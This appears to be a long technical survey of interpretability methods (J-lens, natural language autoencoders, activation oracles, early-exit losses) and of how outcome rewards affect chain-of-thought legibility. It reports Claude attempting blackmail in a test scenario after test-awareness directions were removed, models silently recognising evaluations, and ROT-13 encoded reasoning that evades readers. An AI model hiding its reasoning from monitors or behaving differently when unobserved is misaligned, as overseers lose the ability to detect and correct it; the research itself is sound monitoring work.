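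Averaging over contexts helps explain why the J-lens can show "Mars" where the tuned lens shows "red". Suppose strengthening a Mars direction raises the logit of "Mars" by 1 in the 20% of contexts where the model might name the planet, and raises the logit of "red" by 1 in the 1% where it is about to give the colour. The average effects are 0.2 and 0.01, so the J-lens translates the direction mainly as "Mars". The tuned lens is trained on whole activations, so it can use other information in the activation that a colour comes next to predict "red".

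The words near the top of a J-lens reading are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) also interpret the reading as an expectation over future outputs. They find that it consists mostly of a few concepts the model may use soon.

Averaging can also hide a direction's effect. A direction that raises "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an average effect of zero, although it has an effect in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and are consistent across contexts. A concept without these properties may not appear in the reading even if the model is using it.

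### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. For each lens, they measured how often the concept was among the top-ranked tokens at any layer. They also removed each lens's direction for the concept from the activations and measured how much the output changed.

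| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | Second overall, close to the J-lens on two of the six sets | Last overall, with almost nothing found on two sets | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of removing the concept's direction, two-step questions | About half the J-lens's effect | About half the J-lens's effect | Largest |
| Forecasting the model's next token | Better than the J-lens in most layers | Best in every layer | Worst in most layers |

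Which lens ranks best depends on the question. The tuned lens is the best at predicting the model's output because it is trained to do that, but the same training makes it the worst at showing intermediate steps. It detected almost nothing in the tests on rhymes and on short passages that evoked an unnamed concept. In those tests, the researchers applied the lens at a line break or a full stop, where the next token reveals little about the rhyme or the concept.

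An independent comparison gives weaker support for preferring the J-lens to the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 questions that the language model Minerva-7B answered wrongly and checked whether the right answer was present internally. The J-lens found it in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, but a gap that size could be due to chance (p = 0.125). A linear probe found it in 14 cases in the layers where the study applied the J-lens, and in 18 at an earlier layer where the probe worked better.

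The J-lens did much worse in a small replication on GPT-2. It ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next token in Anthropic's results, so this alone doesn't contradict them. But in GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the next several tokens, which ought to be its strength. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication used far fewer passages than Anthropic did, though adding more made little difference. The J-lens's advantage may be limited to larger models.

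The two lenses can also assign very different directions to the same word. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5 the two directions were almost unrelated in early layers, but their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by the middle layers. *MicroLens* (2026) found the two directions almost uncorrelated through the middle layers of another model.

That study also tested whether adding the direction for another country's capital at the last token would change the model's answer to that capital. The logit lens direction worked for 90% of 79 questions from layer 7 onwards, whereas the J-lens direction worked only from layer 28. *MicroLens* explains that the logit lens direction travels along the residual connections to the output almost unchanged, so the model outputs the word. Changing an answer by adding a direction is therefore not enough to show that the model uses that direction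 to represent the concept.

### Swapping one concept for another

A better test is whether changing a concept also changes what the model works out from it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping two J-lens vectors. At layer l, a token's J-lens vector is its row of the matrix W_U J_l. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and none of the "ant" vector, the swap gives it 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

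In one prompt, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer changed from 8 to 6 when the researchers replaced the model's internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", though neither word was in the prompt. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swaps didn't work merely because the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6".

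To see how much of a concept the J-lens vectors capture, the researchers also built concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space contains every vector one can build by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The limit on their number is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions, so with unlimited vectors and weights of either sign, one could typically build any activation.

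The part of a concept vector inside the J-space, built from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude named the item, they tried to replace it with another, scaling each change to the same size.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
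|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder, with about 93% of the variance | 5% |

When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect. The 5% apparently came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

Some of this difference comes from the method itself, which selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The same comparison on two-step questions is less circular, because the model never says the intermediate concept. On these questions, the J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance and changed the answer in 61% of trials. The remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed. So the J-space part had a much larger effect for its size, although the rest also carried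 information that later layers could use.

### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment on the paper, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts the main finding, that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it.

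Nanda and two collaborators repeated parts of the work on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens computed from 25 passages. The results were mixed:

- The tests on misspelled words and other languages replicated.
- Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- Instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success in making it appear in the lens.
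- The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.
- On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result allows a simpler explanation. A model might represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer even if the model had not reasoned from the country to its capital. Anthropic's evidence that the two swaps work at different depths counts against this explanation for Claude. For Qwen, Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

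Nanda also considers why a working memory should use directions related to output tokens. After processing "Michael Jordan", a model looks up facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which ones will be needed. Many later circuits may use that fact, so it helps if they can all read it from the same direction. Any shared direction would work, and training on a single prompt may push the circuits involved towards a somewhat arbitrary one. But the model sometimes has to output "basketball", so some of those pushes will favour that word's output direction.

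Over many updates, the shared part adds up and the arbitrary parts tend to cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 updates moves the representation by 0.1 in the output direction and by 1 in a random direction. The output parts sum to 1,000, while the random parts sum to about √10,000, or 100. A weak but consistent push in the output direction could therefore determine how the model encodes information. This is a hypothesis, but it fits with the gradient's direct path, which carries the same combination of output rows to every layer.

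It also suggests why the J-lens beats the logit lens. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but quite likely to come later, and the J-lens includes effects on later positions. Nanda notes that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly.

Nanda's doubts in the review are mostly about the J-lens's reliability. Averaging over ordinary text is a crude method that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda would therefore use the J-lens to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour, and other methods to confirm them.

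Some of the safety experiments may also have a less interesting explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the change may mainly have stopped the model from writing such words. The model would then be continuing from text that doesn't include "this is a test", which could itself change what it does.

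### What the vocabulary does not reach

The J-lens reveals meaning in the activations beyond what the logit lens showed. Training scores only the next token at each position, yet some middle-layer activations get a meaning from words the model could say later. Developers may be able to change those activations by training the model on what it would say if interrupted, a method called counterfactual reflection training. But this meaning covers only part of what the network computes. In the layers where the J-lens gives readable results, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations.

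The model also uses the other 90%. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must also have represented the language in some other form, which it used to write the continuation.

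Similarly, removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across many layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. It is less clear whether the J-space is equally selective in other models. In Claude, the length of a line of text appears in the J-lens only if the task calls for it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) looked for this pattern in models that run the same layers several times and found it in only one of them, Ouro.

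Some of the variance outside the J-space may still be related to words. The standard J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". J-lens readings are also mostly noise in early layers, and the post *R-lens* shows that the method causes some of that noise. The R-lens changes how the derivatives pass through the network, for example by treating the number that normalization divides by as a constant. On the word "Jordan", it showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens showed it at layer 20. The R-lens gave no improvement on the smallest models, but its results on larger ones mean that a layer may contain readable information even when the J-lens shows none.

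Other parts of an activation may not correspond to words at all. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its activations. The logit lens mostly gave tokens unrelated to the right answers, and so did a simplified tuned lens that rescales each entry separately. At best, this tuned lens raised the share of relevant tokens from 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper calls this strong evidence that the vectors don't contain answers in a different code. That seems too strong, because a lens that can't mix entries would also fail on a rotated code that a full matrix could read. Still, an instruction such as "give the opposite" may have no single word that a lens could rank first. Methods that describe activations in whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, could express it, but they are more likely to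 invent details that the activation doesn't contain.

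## Text inside the process: chains of thought and descriptions of activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have trained other models to describe activations in prose. Both kinds of text can appear between a prompt and its answer, and both use ordinary words. But training may score only what comes after the text, in which case the loss doesn't require the words to keep their usual meanings.

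### What a reward for answers leaves open

Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. A model first learns to produce it from human text, where every token of a worked solution is a target. The word "twelve" must therefore be likely where people would write it. Reinforcement learning often drops this requirement, because a program checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If x is the question, z a chain of thought and y the correct answer, the expected reward is

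p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

This sum allows the same kind of freedom as a matrix inserted between two linear maps. Suppose a code turns each chain z into a distinct text c(z). If a second model writes c(z) as often as the first writes z, and answers after c(z) as the first does after z, then every term in the sum is unchanged. The two models therefore get the same reward, even if one writes "dog" wherever the other writes "grooming".

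*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a version of this. It defines language drift as the KL divergence between human text and the model's text, averaged over prompts, and shows that rewarding only the answer puts no upper limit on drift. For example, if people write a certain solution half the time and the model gives it probability p, the divergence includes the term 0.5 ln(0.5/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The reward stays the same if some other text leads to the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning on example chains does set a limit, because its loss, −ln p, also grows as p approaches zero. That limit depends on the examples and may be large.

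Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting how far a model drifts from human text limits its reward, and they take this as a sign that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance. That inference is less convincing, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Human text sometimes contains wrong answers, so by this measure a model that never gives one has drifted infinitely far, even if all its reasoning is in plain English. They accept that the drift can come from the answers alone, but reply that on problems people can't solve, ordinary reasoning followed by correct answers would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But that doesn't rule out new reasoning that is both correct and readable.

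The reward still trains the chain of thought, because it raises the probability of whatever text came before a correct answer. Suppose plain English leads to the right answer 60% of the time and a mixture of two languages does so 80% of the time. If the model uses the mixture in a share b of its attempts, the expected reward is 0.6 + 0.2b, which is highest when the model always uses the mixture. If both styles succeed equally often, the reward favours neither.

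### Measured changes in legibility

The best-known early case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025. As Sullivan and Koller recount, its developers reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Penalizing the switches made the reasoning more readable but harmed performance. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mixed languages mainly in their reasoning, and more so on harder tasks, while their answers tended to stay in the language of the question. One would expect this if training scores the answer but not the reasoning, although bilingual people also switch languages without changing what their words mean.

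Sullivan and Koller tested legibility more directly. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, once by reinforcement learning with a reward for answers and once by supervised training on worked solutions, using five random seeds each time. Three other models then predicted the answer each chain would reach using only its first tenth, then its first two tenths, and so on, without seeing the question. In the table, a negative number means chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from supervised training.

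| Base model | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | Difference for outside readers | Difference for readers from the same kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracies before training count a correct first answer even if the model went on to invent more questions. By that standard, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller found a similar result when they compared checkpoints with matching accuracy.

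The last column gives the most direct evidence on whether words kept a fixed meaning. Its readers were copies of the same base model, trained the same way with different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained on answers followed one another's reasoning less well than the copies trained on worked solutions did. The answer-trained copies had the same starting weights and the same reward but seem to have ended up using words differently, much as two networks can solve one task with different activations. The evidence is limited to one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. A chain that skips steps would also score badly on this test, so a low score doesn't show whether words changed meaning or steps were left out.

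*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used 84,000 chains from 12 larger reasoning models to measure how well weaker models could finish a task from part of a chain. Chains from the highest-performing models were among the least useful to the weaker models. This could reflect drift, but strong models may also leave out steps that weaker models need.

Some of the odd text is useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of a chain considerably reduced performance. It is less clear how general the problem is. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, one participant doubts that OpenAI's o3, known for its strange reasoning text, should be treated as representative of future reinforcement learning. Another suggests that some of o3's habits may have passed to later OpenAI models through training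 data. If so, strange text in those models would not be independent evidence of how rewarding a model for its answers affects its reasoning text.

### Training only the answer can change the reasoning

Some developers avoid scoring the chain of thought so that it stays useful for monitoring. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so an update meant to change the answer can also change the reasoning.

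In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on ordinary pairs of instructions and responses, with no reasoning text. The models still gave plausible answers but could lose their properly formed chains of thought. Some of this loss is a direct effect of the training, since examples that begin with the answer also teach a model not to reason first. Still, someone who checked only the answers might not notice the loss.

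*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about reinforcement learning, stated in its title. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning made the chains of thought more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. Worked examples supply these features as targets, but a reward for answers does not.

### Coded reasoning with plain words inside

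Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, created a case in which the activations were easier to read than the text. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "France" becomes "Senapr". Its final answers stayed in English. They trained it on about 85,500 of its own responses, with the reasoning converted to the cipher.

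Fang and Marks then asked 50 questions that each required identifying a person and then a state. One asked for the capital of the first American female astronaut's home state. The model usually worked out the person and the state in its encoded reasoning. When they applied the logit lens, the top token in the intermediate and late layers was often the English word that the model was about to spell in ROT-13. The match was best around layer 58.

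To recover whole passages, the researchers took the lens's top token at each position, dropped repeats, and had a small model turn the list into a paragraph. Another model compared the paragraph with the true reasoning. Layer 58 gave much better reconstructions than layer 40, and keeping only tokens with high scores improved them further. None of these steps required knowing the cipher.

This is consistent with the claim about training. Fine-tuning scored the model on its predictions of the encoded letters, so its output still had a fixed meaning as a forecast of encoded text. Fine-tuning set no target for the middle layers, which apparently kept the English-based code from earlier training. Fang and Marks point out that their method favoured this outcome, because they trained only a small set of added weights on direct translations of the model's own reasoning. A code that developed during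 reinforcement learning might not map onto English word by word, and the middle layers might change too.

### Turning an activation into a description and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce text about activations without needing a correct description for any of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description z. The reconstructor, which has only the model's layers up to the one under study, reads z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss

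L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer samples its words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

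This loss does not require z to be readable or true. Suppose passages about dogs produce the activation (1, 0) and passages about baking produce (0, 1). The verbalizer could write "baking" for the first and "dogs" for the second. If the reconstructor turned "baking" back into (1, 0) and "dogs" back into (0, 1), the loss would be zero even though every description was false. The verbalizer could also write nonsense, as long as the reconstructor could decode it. In early runs that began with plain copies of the model, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

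Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses, and the reconstructor learns to recover activations from them. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80%, while a penalty for moving away from the starting point helps keep the text readable. The words get their ordinary meaning from the starting point and the penalty, not from the reconstruction loss.

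### More informative, but not more truthful

The descriptions do seem to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew something an activation should contain, such as a user trait that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not passing much information through a hidden code. Over the same training, the writing got steadily worse, and the rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat.

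Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation produced rhymes on "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The edit named no odd number, so this effect can't have come just from making the edited word more likely.

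A test from summer 2026 raises more doubt about whether the descriptions are true. Researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B from two starting points. In one run, Claude made its best guesses about each passage, and in the other, they told it to make every statement false. A judge then checked the verbalizers' claims against 1,000 new passages.

| | Started from best guesses | Started from false guesses |
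|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 70% | 68% |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Descriptions that were almost entirely false allowed nearly the same reconstruction, as the dogs-and-baking example suggests. But they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly and stayed near its general theme. An autoencoder whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the passage still explained 67% of the variance. Much of the reconstruction may therefore depend on that part.

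Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false detail can remain if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can use it to infer what the activation was.

Anthropic's tests mostly measured how much descriptions reveal about a user's traits or a passage's theme, while the summer test counted invented names and quotations. A description can reveal more about traits and themes and also contain more inventions, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 24% of claims about details. Anthropic also used much larger models than the summer test did.

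The length of training also matters. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores declined on two tests, which involved naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem and dating a piece of prose. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

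One way to reduce false claims is to reward true ones. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer's description wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the verbalizer rewarded for truth mentioned a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. However, the reward only works for claims a judge can check, and here the judge checked claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

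### Whether the descriptions come from the activation

Several results count against the possibility that a verbalizer only guesses the passage from the activation and then writes a plausible commentary on it. In one, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

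Other studies used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three such models and got three different descriptions, a difference that rewording the text couldn't explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the secret word in most cases.

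The descriptions are less reliable about reasoning. In a 2026 evaluation, three open models answered easy competition math problems immediately, without writing any steps. Before correct answers, 76% of the descriptions for Google's Gemma 3 27B at least hinted at a relevant method, but only 16% looked anything like a chain of thought. Before wrong answers, just one in 78 did. Another language model, which saw only the problem, also invented descriptions, and the best of ten allowed the activations to be reconstructed as well as the real description did. Low reconstruction error therefore can't show that the reasoning in a description took place.

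*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released autoencoders with the same quantity they train them on. No part of that training compares the autoencoders' descriptions with the model's beliefs. Tests with a known answer are better evidence, but they are rarely available for what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to make the signs rarer. That supports using the rate to compare conditions, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

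### Readers that learn from labelled answers

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Developers train it on questions whose answers they already know, often because an earlier instruction in the conversation reveals the answer. The loss is cross-entropy on the answer, so the oracle's output has a fixed meaning on this kind of data. It is a prediction of the answer in the training set.

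The meaning of an oracle's answers is less certain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such inventions harder to detect than a verbalizer's because the question suggests a plausible answer.

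Labels can also come from experiments on the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from another sentence, or removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They then trained language models to predict the results. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

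| Model making the prediction | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These labels record what causes the model's output, which a description of a passage need not include. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders were also tested on revealing whether a hint had changed an answer, and training them beyond the first 100 steps didn't improve their results. The comparison with Li and colleagues' predictor is loose, because the predictor could read the question and the hint, while the verbalizer received only activations. Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that a model can use something about itself that another model lacks. Strictly speaking, though, the trained copy describes the original model rather than itself, because training changed its weights.

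Li and colleagues also trained models to describe features that sparse autoencoders had found in Llama-3.1-8B, using existing automatic descriptions as labels. A model trained this way learns to write what the labelling method would write, including the method's mistakes. The trained model's descriptions predicted where a feature would be active slightly better than the labels did, so it seems to have averaged out some of the errors, though it could not have corrected an error that ran through all the labels.

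### An oracle's blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle more on the model under study made it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and one on the original model's, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

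In the setting with the clearest effect, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained with "leaf" as the secret tended to miss "leaf" but could still name "moon", and the oracle trained with "moon" did the reverse.

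A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had not disappeared. Bersia and Gaintseva found that removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored the probability the oracle gave to the word more than removing it from any other range of layers.

They did not identify the exact mechanism, but the cross-entropy gradient suggests one. Traces of "leaf" were present in the activations throughout the oracle's training, but the correct answers almost never included the word. Training therefore lowered the logit of "leaf" whenever the oracle gave the word some probability, and the oracle could reduce its loss by learning to ignore these traces. If the oracle doesn't mention a concept, the reason may be how constant that concept was in training. An auditor who took the omission as a sign that the concept was absent could miss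 what distinguishes the model.

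## Auxiliary losses that give internal activations an assigned meaning

Activation oracles and verbalizers are trained to read a model that stays fixed. Developers can instead train the model itself so that some of its activations match a target. They do this by adding terms to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + Σ_k λ_k ℓ_k

L_task is the usual loss on the output. Each ℓ_k compares one internal quantity with its target, and λ_k sets the weight of that comparison. The colour autoencoders followed this pattern. Developers can also use a term like ℓ_k to penalize an unwanted internal state.

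### A probe in the loss is an extra output

Suppose each training text has a label, "English" or "not English", and developers want a middle-layer activation h to show which it is. They multiply h by a small matrix V, apply softmax to get two probabilities q, and add λ times the cross-entropy of q to the loss. The derivative of this term with respect to h is

λVᵀ(q − t)

where t is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. The ordinary loss gives the last residual-stream vector a derivative of the same form, W_Uᵀ(p − y). V is a probe, but it now does the same job as the unembedding, so it is also an extra output head. With an ordinary probe, researchers stop the gradient at h, and only V changes. Here the gradient continues into the network's weights.

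The argument about cross-entropy therefore applies to q, which becomes a forecast of the label, but not to h. If V trains along with the network, replacing h with Mh and V with VM⁻¹ leaves both parts of the loss unchanged. A frozen probe removes some of this freedom because h has to suit a fixed V. But a frozen yes-or-no probe reads only one direction, so in an activation with 4,096 entries, it does not constrain the other 4,095 dimensions.

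The extra term also doesn't require the rest of the network to use the label. The network could store "English" along the direction that V reads, store the language again elsewhere, and use only the second copy to predict the next token.

### Applying the output loss at every layer

The simplest target for an internal layer is the output's own target. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), *Deeply-Supervised Nets* added losses at intermediate layers in 2015. In language models, the usual reason for adding these losses is speed. If a middle layer can already predict an easy token, the program can skip the remaining layers (an "early exit").

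Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, train for early exits with the model's own output layer. Their loss is in effect the logit lens's loss, summed over layers:

L = −Σ_l w_l ln lens_l(y)

Here lens_l(y) is the probability that the logit lens gives to the true next token at layer l, and the weights w_l add up to 1 and are larger for later layers. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the middle layer's term has about a fifth of the weight of the last layer's, and each layer's term is used on only one training step in eight. Using every term on every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate.

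They continued training two published models in this way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and Natural Questions is a set of questions with short factual answers.

| Test | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, middle layer | 1,900 | 8.12 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, last layer | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
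| Natural Questions, middle layer | 0.06% | 4.1% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Natural Questions, last layer | 25.1% | 23.2% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| MMLU, last layer | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |

Adding a loss on the middle layer's next-token predictions made them readable, but made the final answers somewhat worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this loss, because the new training also skipped layers at random and used billions of tokens of additional text.

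In the "before" columns, the perplexity of 110,000 for Llama 3's middle layer is close to what a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would score. Llama 3's final outputs are better than Llama 2's, but its middle layer is much less readable through the output layer. Elhoushi and colleagues attribute this to longer pretraining (8 trillion tokens against 2 trillion), and one of their experiments supports this explanation. So more training on the output alone does not gradually make the middle layers readable through the output layer, and may make them less so.

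Later papers report a smaller drop in performance. *FlexEE* (2026) introduces the extra losses gradually, from deeper layers to shallower ones. It reports much lower perplexity at the intermediate layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and almost no change at the last layer. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) makes two passes over each batch, one through the whole model and one through a randomly chosen number of layers, and scores both on how well they predict the next token. A user can then cut the trained model off at any depth and still have a working language model.

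The weights matter because the reliability of a layer's forecast depends on the loss that scores it. Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times, learns a probability of stopping after each pass and weights each pass's loss by that probability. If the probability for some pass fell to nearly zero, that pass's loss would barely affect training. *Looped Transformers* describes two safeguards, a term that rewards spreading the probability over several passes and a minimum weight of ε/R for each of R passes. With four passes and ε = 0.1, every pass keeps a weight of at least 0.025.

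Early-exit training assigns a layer only one kind of meaning, a forecast of the next token. It doesn't train the layer to show a rhyme that the model has already chosen for the end of the next line. The forecast may even compete with this kind of information. In a typical model, changing the residual stream in any direction changes the output layer's probabilities at least slightly. Information that a middle layer stores for later use can therefore disturb that layer's forecast, unless the model keeps the information in directions that barely affect those probabilities. This may be one reason why the last layer's answers got worse.

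### The logit lens as a loss on images

A model that reads images turns each patch of a picture into a vector and runs these vectors through the same layers as the text. The loss scores only text positions, so even the last layer's vectors have no target at the image positions. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, supply one. For a picture with a cat in it, they apply the logit lens to the last-layer vector s of each patch and add

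average over patches in the cat's box of −ln p("cat" | s) + average over the other patches of −ln(1 − p("cat" | s))

to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.5. The gradient moves each patch inside the box towards the row of the unembedding for "cat".

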